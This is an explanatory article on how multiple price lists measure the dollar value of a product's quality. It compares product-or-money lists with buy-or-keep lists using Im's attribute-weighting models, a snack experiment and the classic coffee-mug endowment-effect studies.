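# Measuring what a product's quality is worth to a person with multiple price lists

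## What a price list measures

A multiple price list is a method from experimental economics for finding out how much a product is worth to one person. In each row of a table, the person chooses between the same product and a different sum of money. People normally choose the product when the sum is small and the money once it is large enough, so the experimenter estimates the product's value from the sum at which the person switches. Economists also use the method to study attitudes to risk and waiting, and food and marketing researchers use it to value products such as snack bars, tomatoes and wine.

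A price list measures a product's quality value, q, which is its subjective worth to one person in dollars. *Accurate Quality Elicitation in a Multi-Attribute Choice Setting* (Im, 2023) uses "quality" in this sense and treats it as one attribute of an option among others. An attribute is any feature on which the options in a choice can differ. For someone deciding whether to buy a snack, the attributes are the snack's quality and its price. The single number q covers taste, size, healthiness and packaging, and it can be compared with a price or a payment because it is in dollars.

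Nobody can observe q directly, so marketing researchers have often used observable measures instead. Im's examples include product reports from a consumer organisation, average reader ratings of books in online shops, and the signal quality of a video service. Such measures are the same for every buyer, whereas q can differ between buyers.

### Why asking is not enough

A survey can ask people directly what a product is worth to them, but nothing depends on their answers. Someone who says "six dollars" doesn't have to pay it, so they lose nothing by answering carelessly and can name more than their budget allows. Some people may also have a reason to misstate the value. For example, a shopper who suspects that the answers will influence future shop prices has a reason to name a low figure.

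Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still buy. The best evidence on how much people overstate it in hypothetical questions is *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), which pooled 77 studies comparing hypothetical answers with answers that carried a real obligation to pay. The hypothetical answers were 21% higher on average. The gap was wider for more valuable products and for specialty goods, so a researcher cannot correct survey answers by scaling them all down by the same factor.

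Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than the direct question did. Pricing textbooks recommend these methods, which involve showing people several versions of a product, with price as one feature among others, and inferring willingness to pay from their choices.

A price list deals with the problem by giving the answers real consequences, because the experimenter carries out the person's choice in one of the rows. This requires a finished product to hand over, so firms often fall back on hypothetical questions while a product is still in development.

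### A list for one snack

Take a person to whom a certain snack is worth $4.20. The experimenter offers her the snack against money in steps of 50 cents, from $0.50 to $8.00, which makes sixteen rows. These are the rows around the middle, with her choices:

| Row | Left | Right | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The snack | $3.00 | The snack |
| 7 | The snack | $3.50 | The snack |
| 8 | The snack | $4.00 | The snack |
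| 9 | The snack | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | The snack | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Once she has marked all sixteen rows, the experimenter draws one at random and gives her whatever she chose in it. If row 6 is drawn, she gets the snack, and if row 10 is drawn, she gets $5.00. The other fifteen choices have no consequences, but she cannot know while choosing which row will be drawn.

The switch point is the money amount at which a person's choice changes from one column to the other. This list shows only that her switch point is between $4.00 and $4.50. Someone who values the quality at $4.05 and someone who values it at $4.45 would both have filled in the list as she did. The result is therefore an interval, $4.00 ≤ q ≤ $4.50. In *Quick and easy?*, Asioli, Mignani and Alfnes (2021) count this among the format's main disadvantages. Smaller steps narrow the interval but make the list longer.

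Reading the list this way also assumes that she switches only once. Someone who takes the snack at $3.00, the money at $3.50 and the snack again at $4.00 has no single switch point, and a plain paper list allows such answers.

### The same choices answered with one number

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, introduced a procedure that looks quite different. In the version researchers now use for consumer goods, a person states the most she would pay for a product, and the experimenter draws a price at random. She must buy the product at that price if it is no higher than her figure; otherwise, there is no sale.

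Suppose the person who values the snack at $4.20 states $4.20. If the price drawn is $3.10, she buys the snack for $3.10. If it is $5.75, she buys nothing. The value she states determines whether she buys, but not the price she pays.

Asking a person for the highest price she would pay and then drawing a price at random is equivalent to using a price list. The list would have a row for each price that could be drawn, and she would say in every row whether she would buy at that price. Stating $4.20 is the same as saying yes in every row up to $4.20 and no in every row above it, and drawing a price is the same as drawing a row. The two procedures involve the same choices and the same payment, and differ only in that she gives one number instead of marking every row.

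Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, builds a set of instructions on this equivalence ("BDM" stands for the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure). Participants see a list with a cheeseburger on one side and money on the other, from $0.01 in the first row to $20.00 in row 2,000. Marking every row would be tedious, so Healy asks participants only for the amount at which they would switch and fills in the rest. In an online version, *Eliciting a Value*, people type an amount up to $10 and can watch the list update. One-cent steps narrow the interval to one cent, so the person with the $4.20 snack would type 4.20.

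In the snack example above, the person who stated $4.20 was a buyer and paid for what she got, but in Healy's example, the person chooses between a cheeseburger and cash and pays nothing in any row. The 1964 procedure is a way of answering that fits more than one question, so a researcher who reports having "used BDM" has not made clear what the participants were choosing between.

The two formats are logically equivalent, but people might still answer them differently, because coming up with a figure unaided is a different mental task from saying yes or no to a posted price. Asioli and colleagues tested this in a Norwegian laboratory in 2017 with five kinds of healthy snack bar. Of their 165 participants, 81 stated a maximum price for each bar and 84 went through a price list. Neither estimated willingness to pay nor response time differed significantly between the groups, though people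 found the list easier to understand. With about 80 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the paper cites two earlier comparisons in which the values were also similar, one of them with tomatoes in an African field market.

### Product or money, buy or keep

The sixteen-row list above is a product-or-money list: each row offers the product or a sum of money, m. The other common design is the buy-or-keep list. Here the experimenter first hands the person some money, the endowment E, and each row then offers the product at a price, p, which the person can accept or refuse. Im compares the two designs under the names m-MPL and p-MPL. With an endowment of $10.00, they look like this for the snack:

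| | Product-or-money list | Buy-or-keep list |
|---|---|---|
| Money in hand beforehand | None | $10.00 |
| Left column | Get the snack | Buy the snack at price p |
| Right column | Get $m | Do nothing |
| Outcomes in the $4.00 row | The snack, or $4.00 | The snack and $6.00, or $10.00 |
| Outcomes in the $4.50 row | The snack, or $4.50 | The snack and $5.50, or $10.00 |

Someone who simply adds up dollars switches between $4.00 and $4.50 on both lists. In the $4.00 row of the buy-or-keep list, buying leaves her with a snack worth $4.20 and $6.00 in cash, or $10.20 in all, which is more than the $10.00 she has if she doesn't buy. In the $4.50 row, buying would leave her with $9.70, so she keeps her money. In general, she buys when q + (E − p) > E, that is, when q > p, just as she takes the product in the other list when q > m.

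However, people may not add up dollars this way. To a buyer, a dollar paid may not have the same weight as a dollar received. Im therefore treats the buy-or-keep list as essentially a measure of willingness to pay, and allows that willingness to pay and quality value may differ for the same person and product. This is a reason to keep the two terms separate, although many studies use them interchangeably.

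Three further things must hold before the number from either list is right:

- People must answer truthfully, and paying one random row gives them no reason to do otherwise so long as they never prefer a gamble that leaves them worse off whichever row comes up.
- They must understand the task, because a person who thinks that typing $10 will bring her $10 has no reason to type what the snack is worth.
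- The amount at the switch point must actually equal q, which depends on how people weigh quality against money and takes stronger assumptions in the buy-or-keep list.

### How the method developed

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak wanted to measure utility, not to price consumer goods. They used the expected utility hypothesis, under which a person attaches a number to every possible outcome, weights those numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. Each trial in their experiment gave an estimate of the utility to the person of some amount of a commodity such as money.

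Parts of the idea were older. Healy recounts that Mosteller and Nogee measured utilities experimentally in 1951, though they paid for every decision. Savage, in a 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, mentioned the possibility of paying for one randomly selected question and credited it to Wallis and Allais.

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) contains the best-known early price lists for consumer goods. It examined why people ask more for a thing they own than others will pay for it. In the first two experiments, students at Cornell University marked on a form whether they would trade a coffee mug at each of a series of prices. Trades then took place at the price where supply met demand. Some readers of early drafts objected that participants might be misstating their values to push that price up or down. So in the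 fifth experiment the price was drawn at random from a list running from $0 to $9.50 in 50-cent steps, and participants were told that their answers could not affect it. The results were nearly identical to the earlier ones, so attempts to move the price probably did not produce the earlier results.

Most of the variants described above already appear in that paper. In the third and fourth experiments, participants named a single highest buying price or lowest selling price instead of marking a list. In the sixth and seventh, one group, the "choosers", chose between a mug and cash at each amount, which is a product-or-money list, while another group decided at each price whether to buy. Unlike the buyers in Im's buy-or-keep list, those in the first four experiments had no endowment and paid with their own money, and some borrowed from friends to do so. This difference matters when comparing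 results.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, examined the price list itself, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had used for another purpose. They noted that participants can see fairly easily how the list works and have a simple incentive to answer truthfully. They also noted that each answer gives a range rather than an exact value, and that the way the table frames the choices may influence the answers. They found such framing effects, but concluded that a researcher can control for them with a suitable design. Measured attitudes to risk varied with the procedure, the pool of participants and the format of the table, although people were generally risk averse throughout. Measured discount rates, which express how much less people value money they will receive later, were less sensitive to these differences.

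Price lists did better with products. *Valuation Using Multiple Price Lists Format* (2007), by the same four economists, found that a list can give relatively precise estimates of willingness to pay, robust to the framing effects they considered. This result is more relevant to someone valuing a snack or a mug, but the risk findings are still a reason not to assume that every new layout is harmless. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis are testing one such design detail in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). They are studying whether people's stated values change with the range of prices that the experimenter can draw, which in theory they should not.

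Im raises a different doubt, that the switch point may differ from q even when a participant understands the list perfectly and answers every row truthfully. Whether it does depends on which of the two lists the experimenter chose and how the participant thinks about the money.

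## Choosing between "product or money" and "buy or keep"

A person who simply adds up dollars switches at the same amount on both kinds of list. People often choose differently, and economists have proposed several models to explain this. Im worked out what each list measures under a family of these models. The product-or-money list measures the value correctly under one weak condition. The buy-or-keep list needs a further condition, which depends on how the person thinks about the money she received beforehand.

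### The model

In some models of choice, how much an attribute matters to a person can depend on the options in front of her. Kőszegi and Szeidl's *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* assumes that people give more weight to an attribute when the options differ more on it. Its example is a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months. The monthly plan comes to $936, but one large payment attracts more attention than 24 small ones, so a buyer may choose the plan even if she has the cash. A rival model, relative thinking, assumes the opposite, that a given difference in an attribute counts for less when the options span a wide range on it.

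Im's formula covers both. An option x is a series of attribute amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, all in dollars. When a person compares x with one other option y, the worth of x to her is

V(x|{x,y}) = Σₙ u(xₙ) · w(xₙ, yₙ)

Here u(xₙ) is the utility of the amount of attribute n in option x. It is zero when the amount is zero and never falls as the amount rises. The weight w(xₙ, yₙ) is never negative and can depend on the amounts of that attribute in both options. She picks the option with the higher V. If u(t) = t and every weight is 1, she adds up dollars.

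Im calls this a weighted separable attribute model. "Separable" means that each attribute contributes its own term, which depends only on the two options' amounts of that attribute. The formula would therefore not describe someone who values a snack more when she has more money left over. The functions u and w also have no subscript, so the model assumes that the same two functions apply to quality, prices and cash, which matters a good deal for interpreting the results.

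On a price list, one of the two options often has none of a given attribute. Cash, for instance, has no snack quality. Im therefore defines

u₀(t) = u(t) · w(t, 0)

which is the weighted utility of having the amount t when the other option has nothing on that attribute. The results rest on three conditions:

- **Injectivity.** Two different positive amounts never have the same u₀. Formally, if t > s > 0, then u₀(t) ≠ u₀(s).
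- **Symmetry.** A loss counts for exactly as much as a gain of the same size: u₀(t) = −u₀(−t) for every t > 0.
- **Linearity.** A difference between two amounts counts the same wherever it occurs: u₀(t − s) = u(t)w(t, s) − u(s)w(s, t) whenever t > s > 0. Having $10 rather than $6 must count for as much as having $4 rather than nothing.

"Linearity" is a slightly misleading name, because u₀ can be curved. Suppose utility is linear and the weight is the square root of the gap between the two amounts. A $4 gap then counts for 4 × √4 = 8 and a $1 gap for 1, so a gap four times as large counts eight times as much. The condition still holds, because a $4 gap counts for 8 whether it lies between $0 and $4 or between $6 and $10.

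### Why one condition is enough for product or money

In a row of the product-or-money list, the snack is (q, 0), meaning quality q and no money, and the cash is (0, m). Putting these into the formula gives

V(snack) = u(q)w(q, 0) + u(0)w(0, m) = u₀(q)

V(cash) = u(0)w(0, q) + u(m)w(m, 0) = u₀(m)

The terms with u(0) are zero. In each of the remaining terms, the weight compares an amount with zero, so any distortion that the comparison produces is the same function on both sides. At the switch point the person is indifferent, which means that u₀(q) = u₀(m). If u₀ is injective, this is possible only when q = m. (A real list with 50-cent steps only brackets this point, but the theory can treat it as exact.)

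The condition is also necessary. If u₀ had the same value at $3 and at $5, a snack worth $5 would tie with $3 in cash, and one could not infer the snack's value from the row where they tied.

Injectivity is a very weak requirement, weaker than a researcher would want. Any steadily rising u₀ meets it, but so does a steadily falling one, which would lead the person to take the cash when the sum was small and the snack when it was large. To prevent such answers, many experimenters, including Im, ask only for a single switch point and fill in the rows themselves. Im notes that enforcing a single switch roughly amounts to assuming that u₀ is increasing.

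### What people do with the endowment

On the buy-or-keep list, the person already has the endowment E when she decides. Im considers three ways in which she might treat it. She might ignore it, as money that is already hers and has nothing to do with the snack. She might bear it in mind but keep it separate from the price. Or she might combine the two and think about what she will end up with, such as a snack and $6 or no snack and $10. The options then look like this:

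| Treatment of the endowment | Buying at price p | Not buying | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | (q, −p) | (0, 0) | Quality, price |
| Kept separate | (q, −p, E) | (0, 0, E) | Quality, price, endowment |
| Combined with the price | (q, E − p) | (0, E) | Quality, earnings |

#### Ignored or kept separate

If she ignores the endowment, buying is worth u₀(q) + u₀(−p) and not buying is worth zero. At the switch point, therefore,

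u₀(q) = −u₀(−p)

The left side involves a gain and the right side a loss, so injectivity alone doesn't give q = p. With symmetry, −u₀(−p) equals u₀(p), and injectivity then gives q = p. Symmetry is also necessary for the list to be right for every product, because a product worth t must then leave her exactly indifferent at a price of t. That means u₀(t) + u₀(−t) = 0, which is the symmetry condition.

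Keeping the endowment separate changes nothing. It adds the same term, u(E)w(E, E), to both options, and the two terms cancel.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, breaks symmetry. Im's example uses range normalization, in which the weight on an attribute depends on how far apart the two options are on it:

w(t, s) = |u(t) − u(s)|^γ, with γ > −1

A positive γ corresponds to Kőszegi and Szeidl's model and a negative γ to relative thinking. Each dollar gained adds 1 to utility, and each dollar lost subtracts λ, where λ is greater than 1. At the switch point, q^(1+γ) then equals (λp)^(1+γ), so q = λp.

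If λ = 1.5 and a snack is worth $3 to a participant, paying $2 feels to her like losing $3, so she stops buying at $2 on the buy-or-keep list. A researcher who reads that switch point as q will underestimate it by $1. For the $4.20 snack in the sixteen-row list, she would switch at $2.80. On the product-or-money list she never pays for anything, so loss aversion doesn't affect her choices, and she switches at $3 and $4.20.

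#### Combined with the price

If she combines the endowment with the price, every money amount is positive and loss aversion no longer matters. The difficulty now is that she is comparing two positive sums, E − p and E. At the switch point,

u₀(q) + u(E − p)w(E − p, E) = u(E)w(E, E − p)

Moving the money terms to one side gives

u₀(q) = u(E)w(E, E − p) − u(E − p)w(E − p, E)

The right side has the form of the linearity condition, with t = E and s = E − p. If linearity holds, the right side equals u₀(p), and injectivity again gives q = p. Without linearity, the relation between q and p depends on the size of the endowment.

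Im shows this with range normalization and a power utility function, u(t) = t^α. The value implied by a switch at price p is

q = (E^α − (E − p)^α)^(1/α)

Suppose α is one half, so that utility is the square root of the amount, and the endowment is $10. Suppose also that she switches at $3.60, where buying would leave her with $6.40. The square roots of 10 and 6.40 are 3.162 and 2.530, which differ by 0.632. Squaring that difference gives q = 0.40, so she is willing to pay $3.60 for a snack with a quality value of 40 cents.

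This happens because a square-root curve is steep near zero and flatter further out. Spending $3.60 out of $10 takes dollars from the flatter part of the curve, while the snack's quality starts from zero, where each cent counts most. For the $4.20 snack, the switch would come at $8.76. If α is above 1, the curve gets steeper further out, and the list gives too low a number. With α = 2, the switch for the $4.20 snack comes at $0.92.

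The exponent γ drops out of this formula, as it did from q = λp. Under range normalization, the errors therefore come from loss aversion and the curvature of utility, not from focusing or relative thinking, and someone with no context effects would make the same ones.

### When the weights do matter

Context effects do cause errors under pairwise normalization, a model that Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, derived from neuroscience. The neural activity that represents the value of one option falls as the value of another option rises, which suggests that the brain encodes values in relative terms. In the general version of the model, each attribute contributes

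xₙ / (σ + xₙ + yₙ)

where σ is a constant that is zero or greater. In Im's version, the amounts in the denominator are absolute values, so that prices can be negative.

With σ above zero, u₀(t) is t / (σ + |t|). This is injective and symmetric, so both lists are accurate as long as she doesn't combine the endowment with the price. If she does combine them, the switch point satisfies

q / (σ + q) = p / (σ + 2E − p)

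which rearranges to

q = σp / (σ + 2E − 2p)

With σ = 10, an endowment of $10 and a switch at $3, this gives q = 30/24, or $1.25. Quality contributes 1.25/11.25, or 0.111, and keeping the money rather than paying $3 contributes 10/27 − 7/27, which is also 0.111. She divides the $3 difference by a much larger number because she is comparing two sizable sums, whereas she compares the snack's quality with zero. As long as the price is below E, the switch point always overstates q.

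The error grows with the endowment. With $20 instead of $10, the same person would buy the same snack at any price below $5. Anyone running a buy-or-keep list can check for this error by giving people different endowments and seeing whether their switch points move. If they move, at least some people are probably combining the endowment with the price and not treating money differences linearly. If they don't, people may be combining the two but treating differences linearly, or they may be ignoring the endowment, in which case the list may still be wrong because of loss aversion.

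An experimenter may be able to influence how participants treat the endowment. In Im's experiment, every decision screen in the buy-or-keep part showed a reminder of the $10 endowment, and Im suggests that the results might differ if it appeared only in the instructions. Kőszegi and Szeidl's discussion of framing makes this plausible. A seller can present $39 a month as $1.28 a day, while a friend can present it as $936 in total, and each may change what the buyer treats as an attribute. Kőszegi and Szeidl doubt that 0.09 cents a minute would persuade anyone, but their theory takes the attributes as given, so it doesn't explain when such framing works. For now, a researcher who uses a buy-or-keep list has to make an assumption about how participants treat the endowment.

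### The models compared

The table shows whether the switch point equals q under each model that Im examines. "Too high" and "too low" refer to the switch point.

| Model | Product or money | Buy or keep, endowment ignored or separate | Buy or keep, endowment combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization, linear utility | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Range normalization, loss aversion | Accurate | Too low | Accurate |
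| Range normalization, power utility | Accurate | Accurate | Too high if α < 1, too low if α > 1 |
| Pairwise normalization, basic (σ = 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Pairwise normalization, σ > 0 | Accurate | Accurate | Too high |
| Pairwise normalization, σ > 0, power utility | Accurate | Accurate | Too high or too low |
| Contextual concavity, plain or normalized | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |

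Only the basic version of pairwise normalization prevents the product-or-money list from measuring the snack's value. With σ = 0, u₀(t) is t/t, which is 1 for every positive amount. Any snack she likes and any positive sum of money both score 1, so she is indifferent in every row and has no switch point. On the buy-or-keep list, if she ignores the endowment, buying scores 1 − 1 = 0 at every price, the same as not buying. If she combines the endowment with the price, she buys at every price below the endowment E, however little the snack is worth to her, so her switch point is E.

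This failure matters little in practice. Landry and Webb present the basic version only to illustrate how normalization works, and acknowledge that its rigidity limits its wider use. Their version with σ is meant to be more flexible, and as σ becomes very large, choices between two options approach those of someone who adds up dollars. Still, the basic version shows that injectivity can't be taken for granted, since a published model violates it.

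Contextual concavity, a model by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, needs separate treatment because the utility of an amount depends on the other option. An option's score on each attribute is the amount by which it exceeds the lower of the two options' values, raised to a power θ between 0 and 1. Im extends the results to cover such cases, using a wider class of models in which each attribute contributes a function v(xₙ, yₙ) that is zero when xₙ is zero. The three conditions still apply, with v(t, s) replacing u(t)w(t, s).

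This model meets all three. When someone combines the endowment with the price, buying leaves her with less money and scores zero on the money attribute. Not buying leaves her with p more and scores p^θ. The snack scores q^θ, so she switches where q = p. The normalized version, which also weights each attribute by the size of the difference, gives the same result.

The table also shows that no single assumption about the endowment protects the buy-or-keep list against both loss aversion and curved utility. If a person combines the endowment with the price, loss aversion doesn't affect her switch point but curvature does. If she ignores the endowment, the reverse is true. Suppose she has square-root utility and losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. If she ignored the endowment and switched at $2, her q would be $4.50, so the switch point would be too low. If she combined the endowment with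 the price, the switch point would be too high.

### Which conditions are plausible

The evidence does not settle which of these models is right. Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory experiment and found that people's choices fit relative thinking. Daviet and Webb, in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, found that pairwise normalization captured the variation in their choice data better than either range normalization or a standard model that adds up attributes.

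Landry and Webb review more direct evidence against linearity. It concerns what they call the relative difference effect, the tendency to treat a gap between small values as larger than an equal gap between large ones. In the best-known example, many people would make a twenty-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 jacket. A participant who thinks about her $10 in the same way will find it easier to give up $3 than if she had only $4. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that their model cannot explain the calculator result if the utility of money is linear. To explain it, they have to add diminishing sensitivity, meaning that an extra dollar matters less the further the amount already is from zero.

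So linearity is doubtful for people who combine the endowment with the price, and loss aversion makes symmetry doubtful for those who don't. A researcher who wants q therefore has good reason to prefer the product-or-money list. The buy-or-keep list is still useful for studying willingness to pay, and for that purpose none of the "errors" in the table is an error. For example, the woman whose q for a snack is 40 cents really would pay $3.60 for it. Im recommends choosing the list that measures the quantity the research question is about.

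### The show-up fee

The product-or-money list has no endowment, but participants in laboratory experiments usually receive a fee for turning up, which was $5 in Im's experiment. Im assumes that people ignore this fee or treat it as separate from the other money, because the experimenter mentioned it only at the beginning and at the payment stage. That assumption seems reasonable, but if it is wrong, the product-or-money list loses its advantage.

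Let the fee be S. Someone who adds it to the other money is choosing between (q, S) and (0, S + m). At the switch point,

u₀(q) = u(S + m)w(S + m, S) − u(S)w(S, S + m)

The right side equals u₀(m) only if linearity holds. Both lists then require injectivity and linearity, and neither is more robust than the other.

Square-root utility again shows how far off the result can be. For the snack with a q of 40 cents and a fee of $5, she switches on the product-or-money list where √(5 + m) = √5 + √0.40, which is at $3.23. On the buy-or-keep list, she switches at $4.50 if she adds the fee to the $10 endowment. Both are many times too high, and they differ from each other. Keeping the fee off the decision screens has no downside and probably makes people less likely to add it in.

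The same reasoning applies to any other money a participant has in mind, including what is in her wallet or bank account. With $1,000 in mind, the square-root formula implies that she would pay up to $39.60 for the 40-cent snack. Few people, if any, behave like that. Either people leave most of their wealth out of small decisions, or the formula is unrealistic because it values the snack on the steepest part of a curve and money on a much flatter part. The worked examples are therefore better evidence that the conditions can fail than of how large the error would be in a real experiment.

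### How much of the result is a definition

The product-or-money list recovers q because of how the model is set up. The quality value q is in dollars, and Im applies the same u and the same w to quality and to money, so a snack with quality q is equivalent to q dollars in cash whenever each is compared with nothing. A person choosing between the snack and cash is therefore indifferent when the cash on offer is q. One could also define the dollar value of the snack as the sum of money that she finds equally good, and then no theorem would be needed.

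Suppose the functions were not the same and quality counted for more than money, so that each unit of q had the effect of $1.20. A person would then switch at $3.60 for a snack with a q of 3. It is hard to say in what sense the value from the list would be 60 cents too high. Only choices between products and money could reveal what one "dollar of quality" is, so a researcher could relabel the snack's quality as 3.60 and describe the same choices equally well.

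Kőszegi and Szeidl had dealt with this problem about ten years earlier. In their model, each attribute has its own utility function, and they show how to recover these functions from choices. The person compares an option that is better on one attribute with an option that is better on another. A larger difference in utility gets a larger weight, so she can be indifferent only if the two differences are equal, and the weights cannot distort the answer. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so they set the slope of one utility function to 1 at zero. They also say that the researcher has to know from outside the theory what the attributes are.

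A row of a product-or-money list is a comparison of this kind, with the snack better on quality and the cash better on money. Im's result is more general because the weights don't have to rise with the difference. They can fall as it grows, as in relative thinking, or follow the pairwise formula, and the list still works as long as u₀ is injective. Im also proves that injectivity is necessary, so a researcher can tell which models need another method.

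The assumption of common functions matters once the researcher uses q to predict other choices. Suppose a person's switch points for two snacks are $2 and $4. With the same u and w, the model then implies how she will choose between those snacks at any pair of prices. That prediction could be false, and relabeling the units might not fix it.

Experiments that test these models depend on such predictions. Somerville first measured each participant's values with a buy-or-keep list, then offered a high-quality product, a low-quality product and the option to buy neither. In Im's example, a person values the two products at $15 and $10, and their prices are $20 and $10. If she simply subtracts price from value, she is indifferent between the cheaper product and nothing, but one version of relative thinking implies that she buys it. If the measured values are too low, the researcher will misplace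 the boundary between these predictions. Im calculates that the buy-or-keep list is accurate for the linear version that Somerville tested, but leaves open whether the conclusions would change with the product-or-money list.

The product-or-money list is attractive here because it lets a researcher measure q once and then test many models against each other without assuming beforehand that one of them is true. Im (2024) registered an experiment of this kind in *Testing Multiple Multi-Attribute Choice Models*, with a step that measures quality before the main choices.

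The results about the buy-or-keep list are also testable, not just true by definition. If the product-or-money switch point is q, then the claim that the buy-or-keep switch point equals q can be tested by comparing the two switch points, without observing q itself. Likewise, a person with loss aversion of 1.5 who ignores the endowment and switches at $3 on the product-or-money list should switch at $2 on the buy-or-keep list.

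When the two numbers differ by more than carelessness can explain, the direction of the gap narrows down the possible causes. A higher number on the buy-or-keep list would fit someone who combines the endowment with the price and has square-root utility, or someone who follows pairwise normalization. A lower number on that list would fit someone who is loss averse and doesn't combine the two, or someone who does combine them and whose utility curve gets steeper as money increases. Most participants in Im's experiment gave lower numbers on the buy-or-keep list.

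## How far the two questions differ in experiments

People put a lower value on a product when they have to buy it than when they choose between it and cash. In a laboratory experiment at Ohio State University in late 2022, Im had 85 undergraduates value snacks on both kinds of list. The average switch point was $2.87 on the product-or-money list and $1.87 on the buy-or-keep list, which is 35% lower. Earlier experiments with coffee mugs found gaps in the same direction, though one gap was very small. Loss aversion is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed.

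### The snack experiment

Each participant went through 30 snacks twice, once with each list. The screen showed each snack's picture, name and weight. The amounts ran from $0.01 to $10 in one-cent steps, so each list had 1,000 rows. Participants typed a single switch point for each snack. In the buying part, they first received $10.

Before each part, participants answered six comprehension questions, and anyone who got one wrong saw the right answer with an explanation. At the end, the computer drew one row from one of the 60 rounds, and each person got what she had chosen in that row. Participants earned $12.20 in cash on average, including a $5 show-up fee, and 15 of them also won a snack.

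Valuing the same snacks twice could affect the second set of answers, so 42 people started with the product-or-money list and 43 with the other. These are the average switch points:

| | Product or money | Buy or keep |
|---|---|---|
| Product-or-money list first | $2.78 | $1.81 |
| Buy-or-keep list first | $2.95 | $1.93 |
| Everyone | $2.87 | $1.87 |

The order of the lists made no significant difference. On the first list each person saw, which the other list could not have influenced, the amounts were $2.78 and $1.93, so the gap was still 31%.

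Two participants account for part of the gap. They averaged more than $9 a snack on the product-or-money list and no more than $1 on the other list, which looks more like a misunderstanding than a strong dislike of paying. Without them, the averages are $2.70 and $1.90, and the gap is 30%.

Im also left out a person's answers about any snack for which she typed $0.01 on both lists, since she may have disliked it and a list that starts at one cent cannot show that. This removed 151 of the 2,550 person-snack combinations. Including them did not change the results qualitatively.

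Of the 85 participants, 62 gave lower values on average on the buy-or-keep list than on the product-or-money list. To test each person's consistency, Im counted the snacks they valued more on one list than on the other. Someone with 30 usable snacks had to value at least 21 of them more on the same list before Im ruled out chance at the 5% level. By this test, 48–56% of participants gave reliably higher values on the product-or-money list and 7–11% on the buy-or-keep list, depending on how one counts ties. The rest showed no reliable difference.

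Random answers would put only about 2% of people in each of the two reliable groups, so the small group who valued snacks more when buying is probably not just noise. But the test treats a person's 30 comparisons as independent. If someone typed lower numbers throughout the second half because she was losing interest, she would also pass it.

Because people differ in this way, a researcher who has only buying values cannot recover an individual's q by adding a fixed percentage. A percentage correction would be doubtful even for averages, because the gap was about a dollar for both cheap and expensive snacks. For each extra dollar of shop price, switch points rose by about 29 cents on the product-or-money list and by almost exactly the same amount on the buy-or-keep list. Fitted buying values are therefore about 40% lower than fitted product-or-money values for a snack with a shop price of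 $1, but about 30% lower for a $4 snack.

Another reason Im looked at shop prices was that people who think about buying a snack might also think about reselling it, and their answers would then follow its market price more closely. The slopes were nearly equal, so there is no sign that this happened.

### What the design cannot separate

The two halves of the experiment differed in several ways. On the buy-or-keep list, but not on the product-or-money list, participants had received $10, saw prices, and could turn down the snack by doing nothing. Any of these differences could have lowered the buying values, and Im did not vary them one at a time. The experiment also did not measure each participant's loss aversion. Im describes the experiment as exploratory, not as a test of any particular model.

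It would help to give people $10 before both lists. If the gap remained, merely having the money could not be the cause.

The comparison also cannot show which list is closer to the truth. Im's statement that the buying list underestimates quality by 35% assumes that the product-or-money list is accurate. The previous section gave theoretical reasons to favor that list.

### Buyers, choosers and sellers

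Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler made a similar comparison in 1990 but added a third question. They were studying the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Researchers usually measure it as the difference between willingness to accept (the lowest price at which an owner would sell) and willingness to pay.

"Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem" reports experiments in which sellers wanted far more than buyers would give. In the first, the median seller of a $6 coffee mug asked for $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75 over four rounds of trading. Because the mugs were handed out at random, about half of them, or 11, should have changed hands in each round, but only one to four did.

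But when the same students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum of cash, the number of trades was almost exactly what theory predicted, so the students evidently understood the forms and weren't just bargaining out of habit. The gap for mugs also didn't close with repetition.

A gap between sellers' and buyers' valuations could come from reluctance to sell, reluctance to buy, or both. To find out which, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had a third group, the "choosers", fill in a product-or-money list for the mug. They ran this design with 77 students at Simon Fraser University and then with 117 at the University of British Columbia, where they left the price tags on the mugs.

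| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given beforehand | A mug | Nothing | Nothing |
| Choice at each amount | Keep the mug or sell it | Get a mug or get cash | Buy a mug or not |
| Median value, Simon Fraser | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| Median value, British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The comparison of choosers with buyers is the closest to Im's. Buyers' medians were 8% lower than choosers' in the first experiment and 43% lower in the second. Im reads these figures as evidence of both reluctance to sell and reluctance to buy. But in the original paper, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler wrote that they had "observed little reluctance to buy but much reluctance to sell."

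That description fits the first experiment but is a strange one for the second, where the $1.50 gap between buyers and choosers was 30% of the gap between buyers and sellers. The paper reports no statistical test of either gap between buyers and choosers, and because each experiment used three separate groups, the medians could also differ a good deal by chance. Im's data are better on this point because each person valued 30 products on both lists, and the difference is highly significant. However, the 1990 buyers had no endowment.

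The much larger gap between sellers and choosers matters for the design of price lists. Both groups would go home with either a mug or a sum of cash, yet sellers' values were at least twice as high. A difference in wealth cannot explain this, because the two groups faced the same outcomes. A researcher who hands out the product first and then offers money for it is therefore running a selling list, even if the table looks just like a product-or-money list.

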